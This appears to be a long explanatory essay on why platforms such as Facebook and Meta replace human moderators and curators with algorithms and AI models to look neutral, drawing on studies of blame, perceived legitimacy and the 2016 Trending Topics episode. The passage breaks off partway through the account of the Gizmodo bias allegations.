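# Pressure to appear neutral and the removal of human judgment from AI oversight

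## What does it mean to remove human judgment in order to look neutral?

Companies that choose what millions of people read often face accusations that their staff favour one political side. Several have responded by handing those staff's decisions to fixed rules, algorithms or AI models. New errors have tended to follow, including some that a person would probably have caught.

In an early example, Facebook removed the editors behind its Trending Topics list in 2016. More recently, its parent company, Meta, moved towards using AI models as reviewers in 2026. Such changes take away the staff's discretion, meaning their freedom to decide a case on its merits where the rules do not settle it. Some of these workers are curators, who select, check or describe content that a service promotes. Others are reviewers, who decide whether content or a product breaks an organisation's rules. Reviewers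 do much of the content moderation, which means finding content that breaks a service's rules and removing, limiting or labelling it.

### One post, from detection to appeal

Suppose someone comments under a news story about a protest march that the marchers are rats. The comment may be abuse, or it may come from a marcher quoting, with disgust, what a bystander shouted.

The service first has to notice the comment. Another user may report it, or a program may scan it as it appears. The simplest programs only look for copies. *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation* (Kayyali, 2025) explains that they turn an image or video into a string of characters called a hash and compare it with the hashes of known material. No employee needs to take part at this stage, and even a comment that a user reports may never reach one. Meta says in its explanation of how it ranks content for review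 that its technology settles some reports automatically.

Next, a program called a classifier scores how likely the comment is to belong to a category, such as spam. Engineers usually build a classifier from examples that people have labelled. A language model, which is an AI system that is trained on text and can write, classify and follow instructions, can do the same job from a written policy. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes such a set-up at Meta. The prompt combines an instruction, the text of the policy and the content, and the model returns the probability that the content violates the policy.

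People can also be removed from the scoring stage, because newer methods need fewer of them to label examples. In the workflow that Liu and colleagues describe, policy makers label a few hundred cases to set the standard. Expert reviewers, who take a couple of months to train, then add a few hundred labels a week. A model trained on a few hundred examples by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards for good answers) often matched one trained to copy tens of thousands of labelled answers.

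The system acts when its score, P(violation | instruction, policy, content), reaches a threshold τ that people choose. Some services use two thresholds. Kayyali describes hate speech classifiers that sent a post to a reviewer at a lower score and removed it automatically only at a very high one. *PinSieve* (2026) describes a system that sorts low-quality content using a single threshold. Items below it pass automatically, subject to spot checks, and items above it go to people. In either design, whoever sets the thresholds also decides how many posts people review, so a company can shrink its reviewers' role without dismissing any of them.

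If the score falls in the range for human review, the comment joins a reviewer's queue. Meta's *How review teams work* (2024) gives bullying as an example of a subject where automated judgments may be uncertain, because so much depends on the relationship between the people involved. Reviewers with the right language and expertise look at such posts and can pass the hardest ones to specialists. These reviewers have the best chance of recognising that the marcher's words are a quotation. But a machine can also choose which cases people review. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and Ben-Porat (2026) trained a second model to estimate when a language model's verdict is unreliable, so that reviewers receive the risky cases and the rest are decided automatically.

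According to Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022), after one model makes a prediction about a post, a separate system decides whether to delete the post, demote it so that fewer people see it, or send it to a review team.

The last stage, the appeal, can also run without people. The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's decisions, describes a case in *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* in which a classifier score determined both the removal of a video about a strike at Al-Shifa hospital in Gaza and the rejection of the user's appeal. The European Union's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, now requires qualified staff to supervise decisions on complaints and bars platforms from making them "solely on the basis of automated means". Rachel Griffin and Erik Stallman, in Verfassungsblog's *A Systemic Approach to Implementing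 the DSA's Human-in-the-Loop Requirement* (2024), interpret the rule as requiring people to supervise the complaint system as a whole, but not necessarily to review each complaint.

The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed, which amounts to tens of millions of reversals. The 30% is not an error rate for moderation in general, since people mostly appeal when they think they have a case.

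Fully automated moderation is already common. In September 2026 the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* held about 3.8 billion moderation decisions from the previous 180 days, and platforms had made 43% of them with no human involvement. The share varies a lot by company. Social Media Today reports that TikTok's automated systems handled 93.8% of violating content without human review in the second half of 2025.

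### Two kinds of error

A false positive is acting on an item that broke no rule. A false negative is failing to act on one that did. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) gives real rates for both. Its researchers had the language model Haiku flag toxic comments among 1.25 million posted under news articles. Haiku caught 65.1% of the comments that counted as toxic by the human labels, and it wrongly flagged 18.8% of the others. Those rates, together with the share of comments it flagged, imply that about 76 comments in every 1,000 were toxic. Scaled down to 1,000 comments, the result looks like this:

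| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 49 | 27 (false negatives) | 76 |
| Not toxic | 174 (false positives) | 750 | 924 |
| Total | 223 | 777 | 1,000 |

Nearly four in five of the flagged comments were innocent by the raters' standard. Yet the model was right about 799 of 1,000 comments, so its owner could truthfully call it 80% accurate. A program that never flagged anything would be 92% accurate. Kayyali warns about this kind of claim and recommends asking for two other figures: recall, the share of real violations that the system catches (here 65%), and precision, the share of its flags that are correct (here 22%).

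A stricter threshold would spare many of the 174 but let more than 27 toxic comments through. For a given model, reducing one kind of error generally increases the other, so choosing a threshold means judging which mistake is worse, and political opponents often hold opposite views on that. Adjusting the threshold also requires scores that are spread out. Liu and colleagues found that models which reason in writing before they answer tend to give scores close to 0 or 1, which leaves few useful places to set a threshold. When they had the model revisit its first answer before giving a final one, recall at 90% precision on one task rose from 5% to 59%.

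Better models will shrink some of these numbers, but they will not settle what the right answer was. In *The Use of AI in Online Content Moderation*, Feerst (2022) argues that people keep mistaking this subjectivity problem for an accuracy problem. Nearly everyone agrees whether a picture shows a dog or a muffin, so engineers can measure a program against the truth and improve it. If fifty people cannot agree whether a post is hate speech, a program only produces the same disputed results faster and in greater volume. This seems right, and it matters most for political content, where the accusations of bias come from.

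### What "neutral" can mean

Equal treatment means applying the same rule to every side, whatever the resulting totals, as a speed camera does. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002), a study of how computers changed Dutch public agencies, describes a fixed fine for driving 15 kilometres an hour over the limit, regardless of circumstances. Prosecutors could once reduce a fine if a road sign was missing, but the automated system removed that option.

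Equal outcomes means acting against or promoting each side at the same rate. A school achieves this by giving prizes to the top tenth of each class, even if one class did far better in the exam.

Perceived neutrality is how far the people affected by a decision believe that it favours no side. A football referee can get every call right and still have both sets of supporters believe he favoured the other team.

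A process can easily treat everyone equally and still produce unequal outcomes or seem biased. If drivers from one town speed more than drivers from the next, a speed camera will fine them more, and they may well conclude that the police are biased against their town. Similarly, a platform that applies a rule equally will penalise one party's supporters more if they break it more often. Replacing a reviewer with a program can make treatment more uniform, and it may improve perceived neutrality, since a program doesn't vote or belong to a party, but it does not in itself equalise outcomes. An organisation can therefore offer one kind of neutrality to critics who want another. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* that Meta defended its AI moderation in November 2026 by saying that everyone is subject to "the same set of rules". This was a claim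 of equal treatment, which would not satisfy a critic who was counting removals on each side.

### Where the judgment goes

"Replacing people with machines" can mean dismissing people, keeping them but forbidding them to use judgment, or moving the judgment to those who write the rules or train the model. The Dutch student grants office that Bovens and Zouridis studied did all three over several decades.

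Its officials began with wide discretion and did not always use it well. They might award a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes, and one head of department refused a grant after seeing the applicant arrive by car. By the early 1980s the officials were still formally responsible for decisions, but in practice they pressed a button to accept the computer's. Later, the only individual case managers left were a few who handled objections.

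By then, the discretion had moved to the people who designed the system. To turn the law into steps a computer could follow, they had to choose definitions and decide what vague terms meant. Their interpretation of the rules on travel expenses applied to every student at once, and an administrative court later rejected it. Bovens and Zouridis credit the automated system with ending the personal whims of the old officials, but they worry that nobody had worked out who should check the designers.

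In content moderation, the number of reviewers is poor evidence that anyone is exercising judgment. Griffin and Stallman put Facebook's reviewers at 15,000 worldwide and describe them as bound by rigid workflows and quotas that leave no time for nuance. People also tend to defer to software, so giving these reviewers more automated decisions to check may produce more rubber-stamping and few corrections.

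Human judgment has also moved to an earlier stage of moderation. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) states that the company's experts write the policies, train and evaluate the models, and keep the most complex and high-impact decisions. In the workflow of Liu and colleagues, policy makers label a few hundred examples for a model. Each label is the same sort of judgment a reviewer makes, but it now affects how a great many posts are handled. A mistake can affect just as many. The Oversight Board describes a reviewer who wrongly added a cartoon about police violence in Colombia to a bank of forbidden images, and the system then removed copies across the platform. Of the 215 users who appealed, 98% won.

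Griffin and Stallman conclude that every moderation system is a hybrid of people and machines, however automated it looks. If so, a company accused of bias cannot remove human judgment by automating. It can change whose judgment counts and how easily outsiders can see it. A critic who distrusted the reviewers has no obvious reason to trust the people who write the prompt.

### Other reasons to automate

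Most automation of moderation would have happened without any accusation of bias. Feerst's first explanation is scale. Users were posting 500 million tweets a day when he wrote, and no affordable workforce could read them. Griffin and Stallman cite a three-month period in which YouTube removed 9 million videos and 1.16 billion comments. Cost matters almost as much. Feerst thinks saving a few billion dollars a year on moderation can turn a platform from a terrible idea into a possibly profitable one.

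A harmful post does most of its damage early, so speed matters, and one aim of Meta's 2026 systems is to respond faster to real-world events. Meta also claims that they cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, while its earlier systems covered about 80 languages. In *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Aswad, Carozza and the Oversight Board's other co-chairs accept that such systems could reduce wrongful removals and spare reviewers some of the worst material.

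Protecting reviewers is a serious reason to automate moderation, since the work can badly damage their mental health. York and McSherry (2026), in *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, call this protection the main benefit of automation, but they add that the people who train the models face a similar burden. They also describe a cause unrelated to politics or savings. In 2020 the pandemic suddenly reduced the number of human moderators while social media use shot up, so platforms relied on automation to fill the gap, and they continued to do so after the emergency ended.

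### Telling the motives apart

Organisations can have many reasons for removing human judgment, so attributing a particular change to pressure to look neutral requires evidence. The organisation's own statements are the natural place to start. If it mentioned bias or trust when it announced the change, it has at least stated the motive publicly. But companies choose such words for effect, and one that has given way to political pressure may prefer to talk about accuracy.

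Timing helps show the motive for a change when the change comes within days or weeks of an accusation. It is not enough on its own, because large systems take a long time to build and the company may have brought forward something it had already planned. Insiders can report what managers said in private, but they are often anonymous, they may know only their own team, and some have lost colleagues or jobs to the change they are describing.

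The hardest thing to check is whether another motive explains the change equally well. A company that automates its handling of spam, scams and nudity all at once, while cutting staff, may only want to save money. That motive is much harder to credit if the change covers only politically disputed material or leaves costs unchanged. Meta's 2026 programme is difficult to judge because Harrison Dupré describes it as part of a push to cut human staff. A wish to escape charges of bias is documented if the organisation or its insiders have stated it, even if there were other motives too. If the only evidence is timing, the motive is an inference, and a weak one if cost or scale would have led to the same decision.

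## Why do accused organisations turn to machines, and do people then see them as fairer?

Theodore Porter, a historian of science, gives the fullest explanation of why organisations under attack give up their own discretion, though he writes mostly about engineers, actuaries and accountants. In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), he argued that officials often adopt numbers and fixed rules because outsiders do not trust their judgment, rather than because the rules produce better decisions. An expert with secure authority can give an opinion and expect people to accept it, but an official with little authority and powerful enemies needs to show that anyone who followed the same procedure would have reached the same answer. Fixed rules let such officials go on "making decisions without seeming to decide". Porter calls this mechanical objectivity, meaning authority that rests on following rules instead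 of on expert judgment.

### The engineers who needed a formula

Porter's main example is the US Army Corps of Engineers, the branch of the army that builds many of America's dams, levees and harbours. He recounts in the chapter *U.S. Army Engineers and the Rise of Cost-Benefit Analysis* that early in the twentieth century people usually accepted the Corps's figures on its word, so it had little reason to standardise its calculations.

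The calculations became more important as the Corps took on more work. In 1927 Congress directed it to study every major US river basin. According to the National Research Council's *Analytical Methods and Approaches for Water Resources Project Planning* (2004), the Corps produced a mass of reports over the next decade, using some estimates of costs and benefits to discipline its growing programmes. The Flood Control Act of 1936 then made the comparison compulsory. The government should take part in a project only if the benefits, "to whomsoever they may accrue", exceeded the costs. Porter has described the act as a heroic effort by Congress to control its own bad habits.

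Around 1940, bitter disputes broke out over the Corps's figures. Electricity companies objected to competition from federal dams, and railroads to competition from barges. The worst fights were with other government agencies, the Bureau of Reclamation and the Department of Agriculture, which had their own plans for some of the same rivers and their own ways of counting. In 1950 a committee of the rival agencies published a common set of methods, known as the Green Book, and economists' methods gradually replaced engineers' rules of thumb. The attacks made the Corps's procedure more uniform and left its staff less room for judgment. Porter (2007), in *The Rise of Cost–Benefit Rationality as Solution to a Political Problem of Distrust*, describes the aim as public rationality in a highly impersonal form.

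Experts in a stronger position relied less on calculation. French state engineers in the nineteenth century also estimated the benefits of canals and railways, sometimes using better economics than the Corps did. But they came from an elite school and belonged to a prestigious service, so they could treat the result as one consideration among several. British life insurance actuaries resisted formulas outright. When a parliamentary committee in 1853 looked for fixed rules that would let the public tell a sound company from an unsound one, the actuaries answered that nothing could replace an experienced man's judgment. The Corner House's *Cost-Benefit Analysis* similarly says that politicians and rival agencies could challenge the personal judgments of American engineers more easily than those of their French or British counterparts.

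The Corps's formula still relied on judgment. Somebody had to decide what a day's boating on a new reservoir was worth, or how much of a dam's cost to charge to flood control and how much to electricity. *Book Review: Trust in Numbers* (2024) notes that these numbers stayed negotiable and changed with the politics. The formula did not end the quarrels either. According to the Cato Institute, people in Washington state's Chehalis Basin have argued about flood control for over a century, and cost-benefit analysis has, if anything, contributed to the gridlock. The National Research Council advised against judging a project by cost-benefit analysis alone, partly because a mechanical test pushes analysts towards precise figures that are not always accurate.

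Porter's explanation depends on weak authority, which even a very rich company can have. Nobody elected the staff of a social network, and they have no professional body or long tradition behind them when they judge political speech. On his account, when attacked, they would be drawn to fixed rules whether or not they were biased. But a railroad's experts could redo the Corps's calculation and dispute a particular figure, while someone whose post a classifier removes usually cannot see the score, the threshold or the training examples. The company gets the impersonality of a formula and avoids much of the checking that made the Corps's formula respectable.

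### Newsrooms, governments and a search engine

Journalists use a similar defence. The sociologist Gaye Tuchman observed newspaper staff at work and concluded, in *Objectivity as Strategic Ritual* (1972), that what they called objectivity was largely a set of routines that protected them from critics, libel suits and their own bosses. For example, if a senator says the United States has fallen behind the Soviet Union in missiles, a reporter on a deadline cannot check the claim, but can quote it, attribute it to the senator and find someone who disagrees. It is then hard to accuse the newspaper of taking sides, even though readers may still not know whether the claim is true.

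*The Blame Game* (2011), by the public administration scholar Christopher Hood, treats this kind of behaviour as a general feature of organisations. Hood argues that blame arises when people perceive an avoidable harm and hold somebody responsible for it. An organisation can avoid blame by preventing the harm, disputing that it occurred, passing the decision to someone else, or adopting procedures that leave little individual choice to criticise. Automating a decision can do the last two at once, particularly if another firm supplies the software. Hood also stresses that people react more strongly to losses than to gains of the same size, so an official has more to lose from one scandal than to gain from a long run of good decisions.

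Tarleton Gillespie, who studies online platforms, applied these concerns to software in *The Relevance of Algorithms* (2014). He wrote that companies make a "promise of algorithmic objectivity" when they offer an algorithm's technical character as an assurance that its results are impartial, and that they defend this assurance when the results cause controversy. Gillespie compared this with journalistic objectivity. A newspaper admits that people make the choices when it asks readers to trust its training and professional norms, whereas a company with an algorithm can present the choices as if no person had made them.

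Google had already relied on this promise ten years earlier. In the spring of 2004, people who searched for the word "Jew" found an antisemitic site called Jew Watch at or near the top of the results, and thousands signed a petition asking Google to remove it. Google left the site where it was and posted an explanation. The company acknowledged that the results were disturbing and suggested that antisemites used the bare word "Jew" more often than other writers. It said it generated its results "completely objectively", whatever its employees believed or preferred. The Anti-Defamation League, a Jewish civil rights group, accepted that nobody at Google had chosen the ranking.

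This was true as a statement about intent. Google had automated its ranking because no staff could have ranked the web by hand, and the defence against complaints of this kind was a by-product. But engineers had decided that links from other sites should count as a sign of relevance. Google also admitted in its explanation that it removed pages when the law required it or when a site tried to manipulate the rankings. So it did make judgments about results, including the decision not to intervene over Jew Watch.

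### How a worse machine can suit the company

If people blame machines less than humans, a company can reduce the blame it receives by replacing careful editors with a less accurate system. Suppose, for illustration, that editors make 2 errors in every 1,000 decisions, and each error brings the company 10 units of blame because critics treat it as proof of bias. A machine makes 8 errors in the same number of decisions, but each brings only 1 unit because people put it down to a glitch. The company then receives 8 units of blame instead of 20.

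| | Errors per 1,000 decisions | Blame per error | Total blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editors | 2 | 10 | 20 |
| Machine | 8 | 1 | 8 |

The company's blame falls by 60%, while the public gets four times as many errors. The machine could make up to 19 errors and still leave the company better off.

More generally, the machine is the better choice for the company whenever

errors by machine × blame per machine error < errors by editors × blame per editor's error.

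Because the machine makes 8 errors and editors make 2, the company receives less blame with the machine only if each machine error brings less than 2.5 units, a quarter of the blame for an editor's error. If people blamed the company equally for both kinds of error, it would receive 80 units of blame with the machine and 20 with editors, and its interest would coincide with the public's. The example also assumes that people notice every error, and that an error does the same harm whoever makes it.

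### Do people blame a machine's errors less?

In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, the psychologists Bigman, Wilson and colleagues ran eight experiments on something close to this assumption. In the central one, 770 Americans read about a technology company that hired almost no women because its screening process kept giving them lower ratings. Some participants read that a human resources specialist did the screening, and the others that a self-learning algorithm did. On a scale from 0 to 100, outrage averaged 73.4 at the specialist's discrimination and 61.1 at the algorithm's, a difference of 0.42 standard deviations (d = 0.42), which psychologists would call small to medium.

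Participants also rated the algorithm as less motivated by prejudice than the specialist (59.4 against 74.7). When the researchers controlled for this, outrage no longer differed significantly between the two. The explanation fits accusations of political bias well, because those are also accusations about motive.

The effect is modest and sometimes hard to detect. The first 240 participants in this experiment showed no significant difference in outrage, so the researchers registered a plan to recruit more and expanded the sample to about 800. They had to do much the same in a later experiment. But five replications found effects in the same direction, from d = 0.26 to d = 0.80. The smallest came from the largest sample, of about 1,500 people in Britain. In another experiment, 225 men judged whether the company was legally liable for intentional discrimination. Their ratings averaged 66.6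 when a person had done the screening and 49.1 when an algorithm had (d = 0.61).

These figures show a far smaller reduction in blame than the tenfold one in the illustration. Outrage at the algorithm was 83% of outrage at the person. If an editor's error draws 10 units of blame, a machine's would draw 8.3, and eight machine errors would draw 67. The liability ratings imply a reduction to 74%, which makes the total 59. Both totals are far more than the editors' 20. At these rates, the company would be worse off with the machine if it made 3 errors per 1,000 to the editors' 2. Survey ratings do not measure units of blame, and one hostile congressional committee can hurt a company more than many irritated readers. The reduction might be bigger in a real political scandal, but a company should not count on people to excuse a machine's mistakes.

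The discount looks even weaker when people judge the company. Bigman and colleagues asked 458 participants how outraged they were at the company's hiring practices, before and after revealing the discrimination. Before, outrage averaged 23.6 if the company used an algorithm and 11.4 if it used a specialist, since many people dislike having a machine screen job applicants. Afterwards, the averages were 64.5 and 60.2, which was not a statistically significant difference. Outrage rose less when the company used an algorithm, but from a higher starting point.

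Results were similarly mixed in a sample of 155 technology workers in Norway. They were somewhat less outraged when an algorithm discriminated than when a person did, but this made no significant difference to how strongly they thought the company should apologise, hold an internal audit or try to hire more women.

When participants compared two companies that discriminated side by side, they did judge the one that used an algorithm less harshly (54.4 against 59.7). Using an algorithm also reduced the credit companies received for good results. Among companies with unusually good records of hiring women, positive ratings averaged 41.9 if an algorithm had screened the applicants and 50.8 if a person had. An organisation that mainly feared blame, as Hood expects, might accept less credit in return for less blame, though one that wanted to be admired would think this a poor exchange.

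The experiment that bears most directly on accused organisations varied who had written the algorithm. On a seven-point scale, outrage averaged 5.85 when a human discriminated and 5.52 when an algorithm did, if the researchers did not describe its makers. Outrage fell to 4.96 if the algorithm came from a firm with women in charge and equal pay, but was 5.83, almost the same as for the human, if it came from a firm known as hostile to women. A company accused of bias is in much the same position as the hostile firm, because its critics already believe that the people who build its systems are prejudiced against them. They may be just as outraged when its algorithm discriminates as when a person does. On this evidence, automation protects an organisation best when few people already suspect it of bias.

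Some later evidence points the other way. *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022) reports four studies in which 1,252 participants saw an algorithm as more motivated by sexism than a human who had done the same thing. Bigman worked on both projects, so this is not a disagreement between rival research groups. Public attitudes to algorithms may have changed, or the answer may depend on details of the scenario, so it would be unwise to assume that the outrage discount is fixed.

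### Where the blame goes

A company may also benefit if a machine's involvement shifts blame to someone else. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 199 Americans acted as jurors in cases where generative AI had contributed to a harm, such as the leak of a manuscript or the loss of business data. The jurors divided fault among the victim, the person using the AI, the company that deployed it and the AI system. The researchers then told them that an AI system cannot bear legal fault and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three.

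About 36% of jurors had assigned some of the fault to the AI. One of them had assigned 40% to the company, 35% to the user, 10% to the victim and 15% to the AI. With the AI excluded, this juror assigned 30% to the company, 45% to the user and 25% to the victim. The company's share fell by 10 percentage points, even though the 15% previously assigned to its own AI had to be redistributed.

That case was extreme, but milder versions were common. In 71 of the 97 verdicts that had blamed the AI, the victim or the user took on part of the AI's share of the blame. Some of this is arithmetic, because jurors who scale up everyone's share in proportion add a little to each. After allowing for that, the victim or the user still took on extra blame in 26 of 95 verdicts. Jurors also blamed the AI most often in the two cases where the researchers had written the company in as a cause of the harm.

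Nguyen and colleagues had no comparison group in which a human employee made the same mistake, so their results cannot show how much blame a company avoids by automating. The results do suggest that "the AI did it" can work as a partial excuse, even among people who know that the AI will never face consequences.

The pattern is different when a person works alongside the machine. In four studies with about 1,800 participants, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, described a bank's lending team that had made a harmful mistake, such as rejecting qualified applicants from a protected group. The team consisted of either two people or a person and an AI, and nobody could tell which member had caused the mistake. Participants held the person more responsible when the teammate was an AI, by between 7 and 14 points out of 100, even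 when they had to imagine being that person. In the study that tested the explanation, participants saw the AI as less autonomous, with less freedom to act otherwise, so they placed more responsibility on the human who could have overruled it.

The researchers did not preregister these studies, and they asked how responsibility was divided between the teammates but did not measure blame for the bank. Still, the findings suggest that a company that keeps a few content moderators to supervise a largely automated process may be giving the public someone to blame, and those moderators may have little time or power to change its decisions.

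### Impartial, but not more trusted

The experiments so far concern hiring, lending and accidents, but Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022) studied content moderation in *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*. They picked nine real Facebook posts that might count as hate speech, misinformation or incitement to violence. They chose nearly all of them because an earlier group had disagreed sharply about whether to remove them. Each of 93 American Facebook users then saw four decisions. The researchers randomly varied whether Facebook had supposedly removed the post or left it up. They also varied whether the decision had supposedly been made by a paid contractor, an algorithm, a panel of experts or a jury of users.

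When participants compared the four, 51% named the algorithm as the most impartial and only 9% named the contractor. The most common reason for choosing the algorithm was that it had no beliefs or agenda of its own to apply, a view that a company accused of bias would welcome.

The algorithm gained little from it. While 30% of participants named it the most trustworthy of the four, 34% named it the least trustworthy, almost the same share as for the contractor. Pan and colleagues also measured legitimacy by adding up five ratings of each decision, covering such things as trust, fairness and whether Facebook should keep using the process. On this measure, which had a range of 20 points, the algorithm scored 0.78 points lower than the contractor, a difference that could easily be chance. The expert panel scored 1.81 points higher than the algorithm, which was statistically significant.

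All of these gaps were small compared with the effect of agreeing with the decision. Moving from the least to the most agreement with what Facebook had done to the post raised legitimacy by about 7.4 points. The estimates are rough because there were only 93 participants, but this effect was large enough to be clear. It suggests that a company could replace its contractors with an algorithm, persuade many users that the new process was more impartial, and still face nearly the same complaints from those who disliked the results.

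Larger studies also give little reason to expect people to trust machines more. Molina and Sundar (2022), in *When AI moderates online content*, asked 676 people to try out a system for classifying hate speech and posts about suicide. The study's 18 conditions varied whether an AI, a human or both had made the decision, how much the system revealed about its workings, and whether it had flagged the post. Participants trusted the AI about as much as the human. According to Penn State's *Users trust AI as much as humans for flagging problematic content*, those who thought of machines as accurate and objective trusted the AI more, while those who thought machines were unable to make subjective judgments trusted it less. People who could add their own terms to the AI's list of telltale words trusted it as much as they trusted a human editor.

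Equal trust suggests that a company that automates to save money need not lose users' confidence, but it is less useful to a company trying to win back confidence it has lost. Martel, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) surveyed a nationally representative sample of 3,000 Americans for *Perceived legitimacy of layperson and expert content moderators* and found that people thought expert juries a more legitimate judge of misleading content than a computer algorithm. Their survey confirms the preference for experts that Pan and colleagues had found, with over thirty times as many participants.

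People doubt AI moderators most in the cases that cause political trouble. In an experiment described in Newswise's *Users question AI's ability to moderate online harassment*, nearly 400 people spent two days on what they believed was a new social network, where they saw a moderator deal with a harassing comment. They questioned the moderator's decision and accountability more when it was an AI, but only if the comment was ambiguous. The comment calling the protest marchers rats is ambiguous.

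Explaining the machine's reasoning may help less than one would expect. In *When an AI Says It Is False*, Liao, Lee and colleagues (2026) told 291 American adults that either a person or an AI had checked a news story. Some read that the checker had looked at evidence, others read that it had relied on features typical of fake news, and a third group got no explanation. People understood the evidence-based method better, but it was also more likely to make them think that an algorithm lacks human judgment. People seem to expect a person to do the work of weighing evidence.

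### A little human involvement goes a long way

If people want both a machine's impartiality and a person's judgment, a company might offer them a combination. The evidence suggests that people accept this combination as fair too easily. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 7,651 participants on sentencing, bail and arbitration. Participants saw decisions by an algorithm as less fair than decisions by a human judge. The gap disappeared when a human reviewed the algorithm's recommendation and kept the final say, even if the review was minimal.

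Chen and colleagues use the term "human-washing" for the danger that nominal oversight can make a flawed automated process look legitimate. Courts differ from social networks, and defendants have more at stake than most people whose posts are removed. But people showed a similar preference when judging a tool that labels political slant in the news. *Media Bias Detector* (2025) reports that most members of the public trusted the labels, still trusted them after learning that AI had produced them, and trusted them more when told that people had been involved in the labelling.

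This partly reverses Porter's story, in which the Corps gained credibility by showing that its engineers' personal judgment played little part. Companies that use AI may gain it by showing that they still use some human judgment, however little. This also means that perceived fairness is a poor guide to how much checking goes on.

### Partisans and visible mistakes

Average trust matters less to an accused company than trust among its accusers. In the United States, the loudest complaints about biased moderation have come from conservatives, and there is some evidence that they are more receptive to machines. In another paper on content moderation, *Does distrust in humans predict greater trust in AI?*, Molina and Sundar found that people who distrusted other humans were more positive about machines. Penn State's *People who distrust fellow humans show greater trust in artificial intelligence*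 reports that conservatives were also more likely to trust AI moderation. The researchers suggest this may come from distrust of mainstream media and social media companies. Experienced technology users trusted AI moderation less because they doubted that machines could detect nuance.

Chen and colleagues found that adding a human reviewer closed the fairness gap completely among white and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals. A company that automates and adds light human review could therefore satisfy many of its conservative critics but leave other critics unconvinced. However, Republicans in the survey by Martel and colleagues still preferred experts to a basic jury of ordinary users, though they rated experts as less legitimate than Democrats did.

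Liberals and conservatives will also both accept corrections from an AI. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent Large Language Models* (2026) reports that chatbots which labelled headlines correctly raised trust in true news and lowered trust in false news in both groups. However, in the second of its two studies, most participants chose a bot whose politics matched their own. Users who think a bot can have politics will not assume it is neutral just because it is a machine.

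The evidence so far concerns machines that people have not seen make a serious mistake, or mistakes that people have only read about. Seeing a machine fail can sharply change people's attitude to it. The best-known evidence is a 2015 paper by the psychologists Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey, which Vancompernolle Vromman cites for the finding that people may avoid an accurate algorithm more than a less accurate human. In the experiments, participants could earn money by relying on good forecasts, for example of how business students would perform. Those who had watched the algorithm make errors were less willing to use it, even if they had also seen it outperform the human forecaster.

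Forecasting is very different from moderation, but Pan and colleagues found signs of the same attitude among Facebook users. When participants explained their views, 32% mentioned performance when discussing algorithms, but only 2% did when discussing contractors. Their main worry about contractors was bias. Replacing contractors with algorithms would address that worry for some of these users, but the company would then have to defend its algorithms' competence after every obvious mistake.

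## What happened when Facebook removed the editors of Trending Topics?

In August 2016, Facebook dismissed the curators of its Trending Topics list. Three days later, the list promoted a false story about a well-known television presenter, and Facebook had to defend its algorithm's competence. The dismissals came at the end of a dispute over political bias that had begun in May. By then, Facebook had already announced that it would drop several of the checks that kept false stories out.

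### How the list worked

Trending Topics was a short list of topics at the top right of Facebook's website, separate from the main News Feed. Facebook launched it in January 2014. OODA Loop's *Facebook news selection is in hands of editors not algorithms* quotes the Guardian as reporting that the company backed away from a purely algorithmic approach that year. Critics had complained that users saw too little about the unrest in Ferguson, Missouri, after the shooting of the teenager Michael Brown.

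Facebook (2016) later explained part of the problem in a letter to the US Senate. The algorithm detected sudden rises in the number of posts about a subject, so it could miss Ferguson if people posted about it in huge numbers every day. Curators added Ferguson by hand to make up for this.

Facebook hired its curators through the consulting firm Accenture, starting in July 2014. Most were young journalists. An algorithm identified the likely topic of each user's post and queued any topic that was rising fast. A second program added topics from news sites' headlines. A curator then decided whether each topic in the queue referred to a real, recent event. "#lunch", for instance, rises every day around noon but isn't news.

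Facebook said the curators had to reject as many as half of the topics, mostly because they didn't match a real event. Osofsky (2016) put the figure at about 40% in *Information About Trending Topics*. A rejected topic could return to the queue within 24 hours if people were still talking about it, and a different curator would often see it.

When curators accepted a topic, they wrote a headline and a short summary. They checked the story against a list of more than a thousand news outlets, and if at least three had reported it, the summary could state it without attribution. Curators also checked a shorter list of ten large outlets, which included Fox News and The Wall Street Journal as well as The New York Times and the BBC. A story that led the coverage at five of the ten got a small boost, and one that led at all ten got a bigger one. Another algorithm then chose which of the approved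 topics to show each user.

Accounts differ on how much discretion this left the curators. Facebook said rigorous guidelines limited it. But in Gizmodo's *Want to Know What Facebook Really Thinks of Journalists*, published shortly before the bias allegations, a former curator said there had been no real standard for what counted as news. Managers set a pace of about 20 posts a day and timed the work. Both accounts can be true, since detailed rules on style and sourcing still leave tired curators to decide whether something is a story.

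### The allegations

On 9 May 2016 the technology site Gizmodo reported that Facebook's workers routinely kept stories of interest to conservatives off the list. The fact-checking site Snopes thought the report lacked detail. The main accusation came from one anonymous former curator, a conservative who had kept a log of missing topics. They included Scott Walker, the Republican governor of Wisconsin, and the Drudge Report, a conservative news site. The curator was unsure of the cause, and thought colleagues had either failed to recognise a topic as news or were biased against politicians such as Ted Cruz.

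Other former curators denied deliberately suppressing anything. Five former curators had told the same Gizmodo reporter, for an article published a few days earlier, that they had seen no sign that anyone misused the power to reject topics.

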